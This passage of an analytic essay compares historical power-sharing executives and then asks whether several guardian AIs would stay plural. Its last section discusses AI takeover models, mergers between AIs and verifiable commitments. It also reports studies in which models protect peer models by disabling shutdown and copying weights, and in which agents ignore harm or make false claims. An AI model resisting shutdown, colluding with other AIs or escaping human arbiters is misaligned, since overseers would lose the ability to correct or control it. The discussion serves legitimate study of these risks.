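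Yugoslavia's presidency had the more flexible rule, but its eight members stopped voting independently. Once they formed two blocs of four, they were in effect two members who could each veto the other. In Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model, two members with exactly equal votes are safe from each other. Neither Yugoslav bloc could outvote the other, but they could still fight outside the presidency.

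When a shared government is deadlocked, someone else usually makes the decisions. In Northern Ireland it was civil servants and ministers in London, in Bosnia it was often the High Representative, and in Yugoslavia it was the army. The danger of a deadlock therefore depends greatly on who can act during it.

### Do fixed shares freeze divisions?

Critics argue that consociational systems reinforce the divisions they are meant to manage. If voters choose leaders only within their own community, a politician gains little by appealing to anyone else and risks losing to a rival who promises to defend the community more fiercely. In Northern Ireland, the Democratic Unionists and Sinn Féin overtook their more moderate rivals in 2003. Donald Horowitz, a specialist in ethnic conflict, prefers election rules that make politicians seek votes from other groups.

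Power-sharing most directly disadvantages people who belong to none of the recognised groups. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Bosnia had discriminated against Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, because neither could run for the presidency. More than fifteen years later, Bosnia had not changed the rule. In Northern Ireland's Assembly, the votes of members who are neither unionist nor nationalist count for less on matters that need support from both communities.

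Defenders reply that the divisions existed before power-sharing and that, in many of these countries, the likely alternative was rule by one group or more fighting. They also distinguish corporate from liberal power-sharing. Bogaards, Helms and Lijphart explain in *The Importance of Consociationalism for Twenty-First Century Politics and Political Science* that a corporate system fixes in advance which groups share power, for example through quotas. A liberal system requires power-sharing but lets elections decide who takes part.

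The Dutch experience supports the liberal version, since the pillars' shares could shrink with their membership. In Lebanon the shares were fixed, and those who would lose from a change could block it. The comparison probably makes the liberal version look somewhat better than it is, because Dutch divisions were milder. Frightened minorities may also refuse to sign a peace agreement unless it names their group and guarantees it seats.

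Scholars remain split on whether consociationalism is the best available solution to ethnic conflict. In a survey of political scientists in the United States, which Bogaards and colleagues cite, 29 per cent of respondents agreed that it was, 36 per cent disagreed and 36 per cent did neither. Bogaards and colleagues, one of whom is Lijphart, call this a surprisingly strong endorsement, though more respondents disagreed than agreed.

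### Power-sharing and the return of war

Statistical studies can include many more countries, but most define power-sharing more broadly than Lijphart does. Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie studied 38 civil wars that ended in negotiated settlements between 1945 and 1998. They counted how many of four kinds of power (political, territorial, military and economic) each settlement shared, and found that peace was more likely to last when the settlement shared more of them.

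Anna Jarstad and Desirée Nilsson studied 83 peace agreements, signed in 40 conflicts between 1989 and 2004, to see whether the parties had carried out their promises to share power. Peace was more likely to last where they had merged their armed forces or granted territorial autonomy. Sharing seats in government made no clear difference. Jarstad and Nilsson argue that a ministry is easy to give away, while a side that gives up troops or territory shows that it is serious.

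The survival of democracy is a separate question from peace, because a country can be at peace under a dictator. In *Safeguarding Democracy*, Graham, Miller and Strøm (2017) studied democratic survival using worldwide data for 1975 to 2015 and distinguished three kinds of power-sharing.

- **Inclusive**, such as ethnic quotas: helped democracies survive only in countries that had recently had a civil conflict.
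- **Dispersive**, such as federalism: tended to destabilise democracies after a conflict.
- **Constraining**, such as independent courts, civilian control of the army and protected rights: helped democracies survive whether or not there had been a recent conflict.

An earlier study by Scott Gates, Graham, Strøm and others, with data for 1975 to 2010, similarly found that only the constraining kind of power-sharing, which includes independent courts, clearly reduced the risk of civil conflict. These institutions resemble an outside arbiter more than a grand coalition, since they limit what leaders can do instead of adding more leaders. But countries with independent courts may also be those whose politicians already accept limits, so the courts may explain only part of the lower risk.

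The results on federalism seem to conflict with Jarstad and Nilsson's finding about territorial autonomy, but those results are about whether a democracy survives, while Jarstad and Nilsson studied whether a peace agreement holds.

None of this directly tests Lijphart's theory. Bogaards and colleagues complain that researchers often treat proportional elections, parliamentary government or federalism as signs of consociationalism, although a country can have all three without sharing power between communities. One study that used this approach found less ethnic civil war in countries with such institutions, while another linked some of the same institutions to more violence. Kelly tried to measure Lijphart's four elements more faithfully and found that only five countries qualified as consociational between 1975 and 1995. Bogaards and colleagues think the elements work as a package, which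 may be right but makes the theory very hard to test.

A more basic problem is that leaders tend to adopt power-sharing where conflict is already worst. In a hypothetical group of 100 countries that have just ended a civil war, 50 face a 60 per cent risk of another war and 50 face a 20 per cent risk. Power-sharing would cut each country's risk by a quarter, but 40 of the high-risk countries adopt it and only ten of the low-risk ones do. War then returns in 39 per cent of the countries that share power and 28 per cent of those that do not. Comparing these two rates makes power-sharing look harmful, even though it lowered the risk in every country that adopted it.

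Comparisons can also overstate the benefits of power-sharing, because enemies who can agree to share power may already have been ready for peace. Julian Wucherpfennig, Philipp Hunziker and Lars-Erik Cederman looked for a cause of inclusion unrelated to later conflict. They used differences between British and French colonial rule, which affected which ethnic groups held power at independence. Their results suggest that including a group in government reduces the risk of conflict by more than simple comparisons imply. This evidence supports inclusion, but it comes from former colonies and does not show that members of a government need vetoes over one another.

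## Why some arrangements lasted and others did not

A veto may help keep a shared executive together, but so may outside control, divided armies, the number of members, short terms, peace and a weak central state. The table leaves out Caesar's pact with Pompey and Crassus because it was private, and Lebanon and the Netherlands because their communities shared power without a joint presidency or council.

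| Arrangement | Members | Chosen by; removable by | Separate forces | Term | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome's consuls, to 49 BC | 2 | voters; rarely anyone | yes | 1 year | proconsuls' civil war, then single rule |
| Octavian, Antony, Lepidus, from 43 BC | 3 | themselves; one another | yes | 5 years, renewed | one member took over |
| Tetrarchy, from AD 293 | 4 | senior emperors; one another | yes | none | civil wars, then one emperor took over |
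| French Directory, 1795–1799 | 5 | legislature; legislature, by trial | no | up to 5 years | a general took over with two members' help |
| Switzerland, since 1848 | 7 | parliament; parliament, every 4 years | no | 4 years, renewable | still in place |
| Uruguay, 1919–1933 | president and 9 | voters; voters, at elections | president only | 4 and 6 years | the president took over |
| Uruguay, 1952–1967 | 9 | voters; voters, at elections | no | 4 years | voters replaced it |
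| Soviet Politburo, from 1924 | 7 at first | Central Committee, increasingly Stalin's | no | none | one member took over |
| Soviet leadership, 1953–1991 | about 10 to 24 | Central Committee | no | none | leaders dominated but stayed removable; party lost power |
| China after Mao | 5 to 9 | party elders; party elders | leader only | mostly custom | one member took over |
| Argentina, 1976–1983 | 3 | each armed service | yes | varied | elections |
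| Chile, 1973–1990 | 4 | each service; once, the other members | yes | none | lost a plebiscite |
| Sudan, 2021–2023 | 2 who mattered | themselves | yes | none | civil war |
| Cyprus, 1960–1963 | 2 | each community's voters | militias | 5 years | fighting; one community left |
| Yugoslavia, 1980–1991 | 8 | republics and provinces | partly | 5 years | the state broke up |
| Bosnia, since 1996 | 3 | voters; High Representative | at first | 4 years | still in place |
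| Northern Ireland, since 1999 | 2 | elected parties; London can suspend | no | to next election | in place, with long gaps |
| Nicaragua, since 2025 | 2 | Ortega chose Murillo | no | 6 years | in place, but hardly shared |

One member took over in five of the 18 arrangements, and a commander from outside the executive ended two more. These counts don't show how often such arrangements fail, because historians write more about collapses.

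### Who controls the seats

Whether an outside arbiter decided who held office explains more of the outcomes in the table than any other single condition. Parliament chooses the members of the executive in Switzerland, and voters chose them in Rome and for Uruguay's second council. By contrast, the triumvirs appointed themselves, and Stalin came to choose the members of the committee that was supposed to judge him.

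Several cases don't fit this pattern. Argentina's and Chile's juntas had no arbiter above them, yet no commander took over the others' power. The Directory and Uruguay's first council both governed alongside an elected legislature but still fell. Cyprus had a neutral court that neither side obeyed.

An arbiter's strength is more fairly judged before looking at the outcome, by who appoints it and whether the executive can replace it. Otherwise any arbiter that failed could be called too weak, and the explanation would be true by definition. Stalin's Central Committee failed this test years before he ruled alone. France's councils in 1795 and Uruguay's parliament in 1933 passed it, but rulers in both countries sent soldiers or police against the legislature, so both cases count against the explanation. An arbiter seems to protect well against a colleague who accumulates appointments, but much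 less well against one whom armed men obey.

Cross-national evidence tends to support this. Graham and colleagues found that only limits on leaders, such as independent courts, consistently helped democracies survive. But most democracies have a single chief executive, so this is evidence about arbiters in general rather than shared executives specifically.

### Who commands the soldiers

Meng, Paine and Powell (2023), in *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, argue that a ruler who hands out posts and money has not shared power if he can take them back without consequence. Saudi citizens, for example, get public-sector jobs but have no way to keep them against the ruler's will. Either institutions or the partner's own arms must enforce the deal. Where institutions are too weak to make the ruler's promise believable, only the partner's arms can do so, but the partner can also use those arms to attack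 the ruler.

By this account, a ruler shares power only when his partner can punish him for refusing, the partner is willing to leave him alone if he agrees, and the ruler accepts having less. In Sudan each general could hurt the other, but neither could trust the other to hold back.

Separate forces seem safer when somebody can replace their commanders. In Argentina and Chile, junta seats and troops belonged to the armed services rather than to individual commanders, and separate forces did not lead to civil war. Rome's consuls normally gave up their armies within a year or so. The triumvirs and the later emperors had armies that were personally loyal to them, and they fought one another.

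Members of a collegial executive do not each need their own armed forces for the arrangement to last, since Switzerland's councillors have none. It may be worse for one member to control all the forces, as Terra did in Uruguay when he carried out his coup in 1933. Even then, a coup is not certain, since Terra's three predecessors did not attempt one.

### Numbers, terms and rotation

The number of members explains very little. Rome had two consuls for centuries, while Sudan's two generals were at war within 18 months of removing the civilians. Rule by three triumvirs gave way to rule by one, but Argentina's junta of three commanders did not end that way. Uruguay's nine-member council was abolished once by a coup and once by a vote. The formal model can fit all these cases because the group sizes it predicts will be stable depend on how equal the members are, but nobody has measured that equality.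 The number of members can also be misleading, as in Yugoslavia, where eight members ended up in two blocs.

The idea that short terms preserve power-sharing fits Rome well, since it had them, and also the Soviet Union, which lacked them and collapsed into single rule. It fits Switzerland less well than people often suppose, because only the presidency rotates and councillors usually win re-election. The Directory replaced a member every year, which gave its majority a reason to strike before the next replacement. Yugoslavia's presidency broke down when the chair was due to rotate, and the triumvirs ignored the end of their term. Term limits need someone to enforce them, so they work better alongside an outside arbiter than in place of one.

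### War and the size of the prize

War seems most dangerous to shared rule when it produces a commander whose soldiers depend on him. Long wars gave Caesar and Bonaparte the soldiers and fame they used against the government at home. But Rome kept electing two consuls throughout the war with Hannibal, and the Swiss council kept its seven members through two world wars, though Switzerland fought in neither. Argentina's defeat in the Falklands led to elections rather than a stronger ruler. Single rulers have also emerged in peacetime, as when Stalin and Xi Jinping gained power over their colleagues.

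A council may also be more likely to last when its members have little to gain by taking sole power, as seems true in Switzerland. Bosnia's presidency also has little power to seize. In Rome, sole power became more valuable as the empire grew, and violence increased. But Argentina, Chile and Uruguay had much more centralised governments, and no member took over Argentina's junta or Uruguay's second council. Whether a member took over Chile's junta is disputed. Sharing power also makes the top post less valuable, so its low value may partly result from lasting power-sharing.

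Two conditions together fit the table best: someone outside the executive controls who holds its seats, and the soldiers don't depend on one person. Switzerland, Uruguay after 1952 and Rome before the first century BC met both conditions. At least one was missing in each of the five takeovers. A good fit is to be expected, because the conditions were chosen after the outcomes were known. They also explain little about Cyprus or Yugoslavia, where the members disagreed about the state itself.

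### Claus's argument for a plural executive

The legal scholar Laurence Claus proposed a more general explanation in 2025. He argued that officials follow a constitution because each expects the others to. If they begin to expect that everyone will follow a particular person instead, real power moves to that person even though the text stays the same.

A committee that answers to nobody outside has no lasting purpose beyond its members' own interests, so they start to prey on one another. Its subordinates also can't be sure whom to please. A prosecutor deciding whether to charge a friend of one of five junta members can't tell whose favour will matter next year. Under one ruler, he only has to consider what that ruler would want. Subordinates therefore become loyal to one person, which makes the system easier to run. Claus concludes that such committees tend to be temporary and end in either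 democracy or one-man rule.

The same process threatens democracies with a single president or prime minister. A chief executive can hire, dismiss, spend and prosecute, and can use favours and fear to fill courts and legislatures with dependants. These bodies then continue to meet but obey the leader they were supposed to check. A single top office also raises the stakes of elections. Opponents gain if the government fails, so they obstruct it, and the leader can cite the obstruction as a reason to remove checks.

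Claus's remedy is a plural executive, in which no member stands out enough to attract this loyalty. His example is Christoph Blocher, who could not stand out as one of seven. When Blocher's party later put him forward for a vacancy, parliament rejected him a second time. Claus ranks divided executives, such as those of American states with an independent attorney general, second best because each official still heads a separate hierarchy. He would also bar parties from elections if one person controls them.

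The argument explains Stalin's rise well, and also Terra's, since Terra was a single president alongside a council. It explains less well why some committees lasted when no electorate controlled them. China's leaders shared power for about three decades, and Chile's junta kept its vetoes for more than 16 years. Claus allows one kind of exception, the American South under racial segregation, where officials shared power for generations because they answered to white voters while oppressing Black people. One could extend this to Chile by arguing that each commander answered to his service. But if answering to any group of supporters counts as accountability, almost every committee is accountable.

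The democratic half of the argument depends heavily on Switzerland. Claus also has to explain why many democracies with one chief executive have lasted, and why the Directory did not. Altman notes that Uruguay is the only robust democracy to have switched twice between single and collegial executives. Altman's test found that Uruguay's councils made no difference to its level of democracy, which is hard to reconcile with the view that they bring a large benefit.

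Claus may also be crediting the council with effects of the electoral system. He says himself that proportional representation keeps any one party from controlling the Swiss parliament and hence the council. In *Professor Arend Lijphart*, an interview by the European Center for Populism Studies, Lijphart also connects strongman rule with constitutional design. But he recommends parliamentary government and proportional representation, which are compatible with having a prime minister.

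### Hamilton's argument for a single executive

Alexander Hamilton argued in *The Federalist 70*, published in March 1788, that the proposed American presidency should have one holder. He wrote that an executive needs "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch", and that each added member reduces these qualities. Delay can improve a law, and opposition in a legislature has to stop after the vote, but a member of an executive who disagrees with a measure can keep weakening it while others carry it out. Hamilton added that people tend to oppose plans they had no part in making, and that the followers of rival executives may split the country.

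Hamilton thought an even more serious problem with a plural executive was that it hides responsibility. New York's governor shared the power of appointment with a council. When they made a scandalous appointment, the governor blamed the council and its members blamed him for the nomination, so voters could not tell whom to punish.

Hamilton also denied that several rulers are safer than one. He argued that the public can watch a single person more closely, and that a council of six to twelve is small enough for "an artful leader" to unite and use the influence of all its members. His example was Rome's second board of ten.

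Cannae and Uruguay's slow economic decisions support Hamilton's charge about speed, though the Swiss council arranged a bank rescue over a weekend. Hamilton was surprised that Rome's consuls had not quarrelled more. He credited their shared class interest and their custom of dividing the work by lot, with one staying in the city. This division does not fit the middle Republic, when both consuls usually went to war, but by citing it he concedes that colleagues with separate tasks can avoid much of the trouble he predicts.

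The Swiss custom that all seven councillors defend a decision in public hides who voted for it, as Hamilton feared. Blocher's removal, which Claus cites as proof of individual responsibility, was mostly about his own conduct and party rivalry. But a single executive can hide responsibility too. King (2016), in *In Favor of "Leader Proofing"*, describes how, after a gunman wounded Ronald Reagan in 1981, three aides made most of his domestic policy decisions for much of his first term, and these went out with his approval. A single executive's speed also depends on the leader's health. When Winston Churchill had a stroke in 1953, a colleague chaired the cabinet and government went on much as before.

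Hamilton's claim about safety has the most to explain away. Close watching did not stop Terra in 1933, because he controlled the police.

### Brown on how shared rulers behave

In *Against the Führerprinzip* (the Nazi principle of obeying the leader), the historian of communism Archie Brown (2016) argues that among dictatorships, collective leadership is usually a "lesser evil" than one-man rule because it is less likely to commit murder on an enormous scale. In 1937 and 1938, under Stalin's personal rule, the authorities arrested almost 1.6 million people and shot about 682,000. Mao's Great Leap Forward killed at least 30 million, mainly by starvation. Brown finds that the Soviet 1920s and the years after Stalin and Mao died were much less lethal.

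Brown also thinks groups make fewer disastrous mistakes if their members can speak freely. Hitler decided alone in 1940 to break his pact with the Soviet Union, and generals who had doubts kept quiet. Stalin convinced himself that Germany would not attack in 1941. The day before it did, his police chief ordered harsh punishment for four officers who had kept sending warnings.

In transitions to democracy, Brown prefers leaders who persuade. Until March 1990 the Politburo could have removed Mikhail Gorbachev at any moment, so he persuaded his colleagues to accept reforms that threatened their interests. Because they shared responsibility for the decisions, they found it harder to resist them later.

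Brown does not claim that shared rule lasts. In democracies, he mostly means a strong team under one leader. His model is Clement Attlee's British government of 1945 to 1951, in which ministers had wide autonomy but Attlee was still prime minister. This example supports open discussion more than rule by equals.

Some cases also fit Brown's comparison of regimes poorly. The Soviet famine of 1932 and 1933 killed more than five million people, when Stalin was already the strongest leader but, by Gill's classification, still generally worked through the Politburo. Argentina's officers shared power and murdered thousands. Their crimes were far smaller than Stalin's or Mao's, so they do not refute Brown's claim about scale, but they show that colleagues who check one another may still agree to kill other people.

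### Few cases and chosen designs

Six conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, but the table has only 18 rows. The conditions also come in clusters. Switzerland has nearly all the favourable ones and Sudan had almost none, so comparing the two cannot show which condition mattered. *Inclusion, Dispersion, and Constraint* (Strøm, Gates and colleagues, 2017) found similar clusters worldwide. Countries emerging from civil conflict often guarantee rival groups a share of office but seldom have strong limits on leaders, which are much more common in electoral democracies.

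Societies that already dislike strong leaders may also be the ones that choose councils. King notes that foreign audiences can never name a Swiss politician and sees no "leader addiction" in the country. Uruguay was unusual before its second council began. *Uruguay Introduces Government by Committee*, written soon afterwards, describes the presidents of the other nine South American countries as dictators or men who had once held dictatorial power. In Switzerland and Uruguay, the council may therefore be a result of restraint rather than its cause. Graham and colleagues reduce a related problem by measuring institutions first and democratic survival later, but a lasting political culture could still influence both.

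Stalin said in the 1920s that Russians were used to being led by one person and must have one again, according to a letter recounted in The Independent's review of Archie Brown's *The Myth of the Strong Leader*. He had an obvious interest in believing this. Soviet leaders shared power more widely after his death than before it, so habit alone cannot explain single rule there.

The rarity of plural executives does not prove that they fail. At the American constitutional convention, the New Jersey Plan proposed an executive of several members whom Congress would elect and could recall. Democracy Paradox's *Two New Members Elected to the Swiss Federal Council* (2022) suggests that councils might be common today if the United States and France had adopted them, because so many countries copied their constitutions. Claus adds that the delegates expected George Washington to be the first president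 and designed the office partly around him.

Uruguay offers the best chance to separate the effects of institutional design from those of politicians' willingness to share power, because it tried both a collegial executive and a single president more than once. But its politicians changed systems when a crisis or a party bargain gave them a reason to, so the effects of each change are hard to separate from the circumstances that led to it.

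## Whether AI systems guarding humanity would stay plural

Uruguay tried both collegial and single executives, but nobody has yet built an AI to guard humanity. The case for or against having several such AIs therefore rests on argument, comparison with human rulers, and experiments with groups of much weaker systems.

Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, look for ways to ensure that no AI anywhere on Earth is dangerous. One is to let the first superintelligent AI prevent the creation of any others. Another is to create a net of AIs that police one another and stay in balance. To resemble a collegial executive, such a net would need several AIs of comparable power, each able to resist any of the others. It could collapse into single rule if one AI disabled or absorbed the others, or if they all agreed to merge.

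### A singleton can have many members

The word "singleton" can describe arrangements other than a single AI that has defeated its rivals. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) counts a democratic world republic as a possible singleton, and even a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers favour one another. A singleton may contain many independent agents with different goals. A council of AIs that jointly governed the world and had no outside rivals would therefore already be a singleton, even if its members checked one another.

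Bostrom thinks it "more likely true than not" that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. That could come true without a shared leadership collapsing into single rule. One of his reasons is the long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and international bodies. But that trend concerns how much territory one authority covers, which can grow while several people share the authority. Rome grew from a city into an empire while it still elected two consuls.

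His other main reason, which bears more directly on protective AIs, is that whoever gets a decisive technological lead could use it to stop everyone else from catching up. Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* adds that a world that starts with several superintelligent systems could still end up with one, through a second technological leap or by treaty.

### Attack, defence and a head start

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model the takeover route in *The Polarity Problem*. In their simplest version, the first powerful AI prepares an attack that would disable its rival permanently, while the second prepares a defence. The first AI ends up alone if

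attack time < defence time + lag,

where the lag is how much later the second AI started. The table applies this rule to invented numbers.

| Days to prepare an attack | Days to prepare a defence | Lag in days | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 15 | both survive |
| 30 | 10 | 25 | one AI |
| 30 | 40 | 0 | one AI |
| 30 | 0 (ready at launch) | 25 | both survive |

Launching two AIs on the same day removes the lag, but neither is safe if attacks are quicker to prepare than defences, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think they may well be. In cybersecurity, an attacker who finds one weakness can usually exploit it, because a defender who has found only one has probably found a different one. Defenders do better once they have the resources to find and fix nearly all the weaknesses. Designers could also finish the defences before launch, but this would be harder than the model suggests,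 because the model assumes that a finished defence stops every later attack.

When the AIs can choose what to do, the leader nearly always attacks unless failure carries a large penalty. That penalty could be retaliation, or a loss of trade if each AI made something the others needed. An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has more reason to defend itself. Extra rivals help too, since an attacker must beat all of them to rule alone. An attacker with an independent 90 per cent chance of beating each of seven rivals would beat all seven only 48 per cent of the time. But if the seven had the same flaw, one method could work on all of them, and the chance would be 90 per cent again.

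Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that the AIs will not bargain. A weaker AI that made concessions today could still be attacked tomorrow, which is the commitment problem that Sudan's generals had. This assumption explains why their advice to make each AI less certain of its rivals' capabilities conflicts with other models of shared rule. In Svolik's model, for example, a leader escapes his allies' control because they cannot see him growing stronger. Uncertainty may deter attacks when AIs can't make deals, but if they can, each needs to see whether the others are keeping them.

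Both philosophers tentatively prefer a world with several AIs. So does the essay *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, which argues that a single centre of control could make its values permanent, attract ruthless people and be a single point of failure. The essay concedes that repeated takeover attempts could make a plural world unstable, but it mostly discusses whether plurality is desirable rather than whether it would last. Its claim that institutions with several centres of power have historically proved more resilient is too sweeping for shared executives, many of which collapsed within a few years.

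### Would the conditions that helped human rulers hold?

Humans would have to be the outside arbiter, with the authority to switch off any one of the AIs. Controlling data centres and electricity would give them some means of doing so. But the French and Uruguayan legislatures also had legal authority, and they lost to leaders whom armed men obeyed. An AI strong enough to guard humanity might be much harder to overrule than Terra was. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein leave open whether humans could detect and disable such systems.

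The arbiter might need the other AIs to help it remove a member, and there is some evidence that they would resist. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested models from several developers, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. All of them acted in some cases to protect another model without being given that goal. Their methods included disabling shutdown processes and copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another location. This behavior would make it harder for an arbiter to remove a dangerous AI. It might also make the AIs less willing to remove one another, which would help preserve their number but weaken the check on each.

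**Separate control of force** would be fairly easy to arrange at the start. Each AI could run on its own hardware, in a different country and under a different organisation. If each organisation held a seat and could replace the AI that filled it, the arrangement would resemble the juntas of Argentina and Chile. It is less clear that the forces would stay separate. A successful cyberattack could give one AI control of another's computers, much as Octavian won over Lepidus's legions by walking into their camp.

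**Limited terms.** A term limit for an AI would be a date on which a newer model replaced it. Someone would have to enforce that date, and an AI that expected its successor to have different aims would have a reason to act before it was replaced, as three members of the French Directory did in 1797. Replacing the AIs one at a time would also upset the balance of power among them, because each newcomer would probably be stronger than those still in place. Replacing them all together avoids this problem but could give them all the same new flaw.

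Slow growth makes it easier for weaker AIs to unite against a leader, because they can stop it only if it isn't already stronger than all of them combined. If every AI doubles its strength in time T and the leader is ahead of the rest by time L, the leader is 2^(L/T) times as strong as each rival. With a three-month lead and a six-month doubling time, the leader is about 1.4 times as strong, so any two rivals together outweigh it. With the same lead and a one-month doubling time, it is eight times as strong, and stopping it would take nine rivals.

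This calculation assumes that the lead stays the same length. The lead would widen if a stronger AI also got more chips and money, but diminishing returns would let the others catch up. Outsiders could measure some of the growth by metering chips and electricity. Software improvements are harder to see, and an AI could accumulate them quietly, as Stalin did with appointments.

**Foresight.** An AI might refuse to join a plot because it foresaw, as Zinoviev and Kamenev did not, that it would be the next victim. But in the formal model, foresight protects only groups that are already stable. In an unstable group, the plotters foresee that they will be safe afterwards, so they go ahead. Better reasoning may not make AIs more restrained either. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) cites tests in which stronger reasoners betrayed their partners more readily in games played only once. A council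 would meet many times, but a takeover that permanently disabled the other members would leave no further rounds.

### What AIs could do that human rulers could not

Stalin needed years to place loyal people across the Soviet Union, and any of them might have turned against him. An AI that gained more hardware could fill it with copies of itself, which would share its aims from the first day. It would depend much less on subordinates who might refuse an order, and this pushes strongly towards consolidation of power.

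Copying can also work against single rule. If humans kept a backup of each AI, they could restore one that another AI had deleted, provided they still controlled enough hardware to run it. In the formal model, single rule is harder to reach when members who lose their seats keep their strength.

In his talk *When does competition lead to recognisable values*, the researcher Beren Millidge suggested that competition among advanced AIs might favour things people already value, such as friendship, play and democracy. One commenter on the talk disagreed and pointed to AIs that merge or copy themselves. If copying works better than variety, competition could fill the available hardware with one kind of AI.

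AIs may also share training data and methods. According to *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), earlier work on negotiation found that agents with similar training can converge on correlated strategies. Shared training could keep the number of AIs stable, because AIs with the same aims have little reason to conquer one another. But it could also give them the same blind spots, and then seven AIs would provide little more protection than one.

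In a thought experiment by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values. A single AI would therefore probably not share them, while about a tenth of a large population would. With ten AIs, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one shares human values, but only if the chances are independent. If one training method decides the outcome for all ten, the chance is still 10 per cent. Using different developers would make the AIs more independent, but it would also give them more to disagree about.

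AIs need not die, so a group of them could avoid the loss of a member, which broke up the Tetrarchy and unsettles any stable group in the formal model. But death can also end single rule. Soviet leaders went back to sharing power in 1953 because Stalin had died. Bostrom suggests that a singleton might be "perpetually stable" if its surveillance and other security technologies were good enough.

Whether single rule can end matters a lot over long periods. If shared rule has a 1 per cent chance each year of turning into single rule, and single rule has a 4 per cent chance of turning back, rulers share power 80 per cent of the time in the long run. If a single AI never loses power, the same 1 per cent risk leaves shared rule a 37 per cent chance of surviving a century, and that chance keeps falling towards zero. Shared rule among AIs would therefore need a lower yearly risk than would be acceptable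 among people, or a risk that fell over time.

### Promises that others can check

Programs might be able to prove to each other that they will keep their word, which human plotters can't do. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) studies games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code before it acts. A program can then follow the rule "cooperate if and only if I can verify that you will cooperate", as *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) puts it.

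Being able to verify one another's commitments would help the AIs keep power shared if they all committed to defend any member that came under attack. But in a stable trio, each member is protected because the other two fear each other, and two plotters could use verified commitments to overcome that fear. The effect of verification therefore depends on which commitments the AIs make first and whether anyone forbids the other commitments.

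Two programs that can read each other's code won't necessarily cooperate either. Suppose each ignores the other's code and attacks. If attacking was already each side's best reply to an attack when the code was hidden, neither can do better by changing only its own program, because the other will attack regardless.

Reading code has also proved difficult in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* describes a 2013 tournament in which program analysis was so fragile that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that being able to simulate another agent can make new threats possible, and that language models have both cooperated and deceived in such games. A large neural network is much harder to interpret than a short program, and an AI would also have to prove that it was running the code it showed.

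If AIs could solve these problems, they might go further and merge. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) attributes this expectation to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. In the ideal version, the AIs read one another's code and negotiate how much control over the future each should have. They then adopt a shared utility function, a single set of goals that gives weight to what each wanted.

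A hypothetical example shows why two AIs might merge. Together they control resources worth 100. If they fought, the first would win 60 per cent of the time, but the fight would destroy a fifth of the resources, so fighting is worth 48 to the first and 32 to the second. If they instead split the resources 60 to 40 and each used a tenth of its share to guard against the other, they would keep 54 and 36. A merged AI that divided its efforts 60 to 40 between their goals would give both of them more. But the merger saves resources because the AIs no longer guard against each other, and humans wanted several AIs so that they would watch one another.

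None of the human cases ends in a merger, because people cannot become one person, though Antony and Octavian could join their families by marriage. A merger is also harder to resist than a coup, because no member loses and so none has a reason to warn others. To prevent one, humans would have to notice it and object, or designers would have to give the AIs a preference for staying separate. A merger could happen gradually, through shared planning and security tools, with no clear date when several AIs became one. However, it needs far more trust than ordinary cooperation, and an AI that misjudged its partner could lose everything. Methods that could establish that trust might also help humans check what the AIs were doing.

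### What experiments with groups of AIs have found

Having several guards is useful only if each keeps watch. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The study used five of Anthropic's Claude models and usually ran each combination of model and team design about 30 times.

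In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 1 to 5 points for the other two models. More capable models did not always do worse in teams. In a second task, which was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

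Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tested the finished program on real data less often, and when they noticed harm, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else. On the sepsis task, differences in testing, discovering harm and trying to fix it accounted for 84 per cent of the gap. The explanation fits the news task less well, because these behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap there for only one model.

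Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with a designated safety lead who could change any file in the project. This remedy fits poorly with a council of equals, because it worked partly by giving one member authority over everyone's work. In separate tasks that involved writing consulting proposals, an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command also helped, in a role closer to that of an outside arbiter.

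The agents in these teams had a common goal and no reason to compete. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested agents that each served a different user and shared resources such as a calendar or a budget. In every setting, the groups did worse than a single agent serving all the users. In the personal assistant setting, the single agent fulfilled a targeted request about twice as often as the separate agents, which stalled, overrode one another and made false claims. No agent seized power, but results like these would give humans a practical reason to put one AI in charge.

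*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that comes closer to politics. Its simulation, *Emergence World*, puts ten agents in a town where they make their own laws and can also steal, fight and burn down buildings. Nothing outside their shared rules makes them comply. A town of Grok agents lost all ten within four days amid extreme violence. A town of GPT-5-mini agents also lost all ten, but with little violence. A town of Gemini agents kept all ten despite conflict and destruction, and a mixed town kept three. Chance may explain part of the difference if each model had only one town.

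Unequal power seems to make cooperation harder. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four agents shared a resource for twelve rounds, and some could act earlier or had greater rights to take from it. Cooperation that worked among equals did not carry over to these groups. However, the agents could not punish one another or form coalitions, which are the main tools human colleagues use against a leader.

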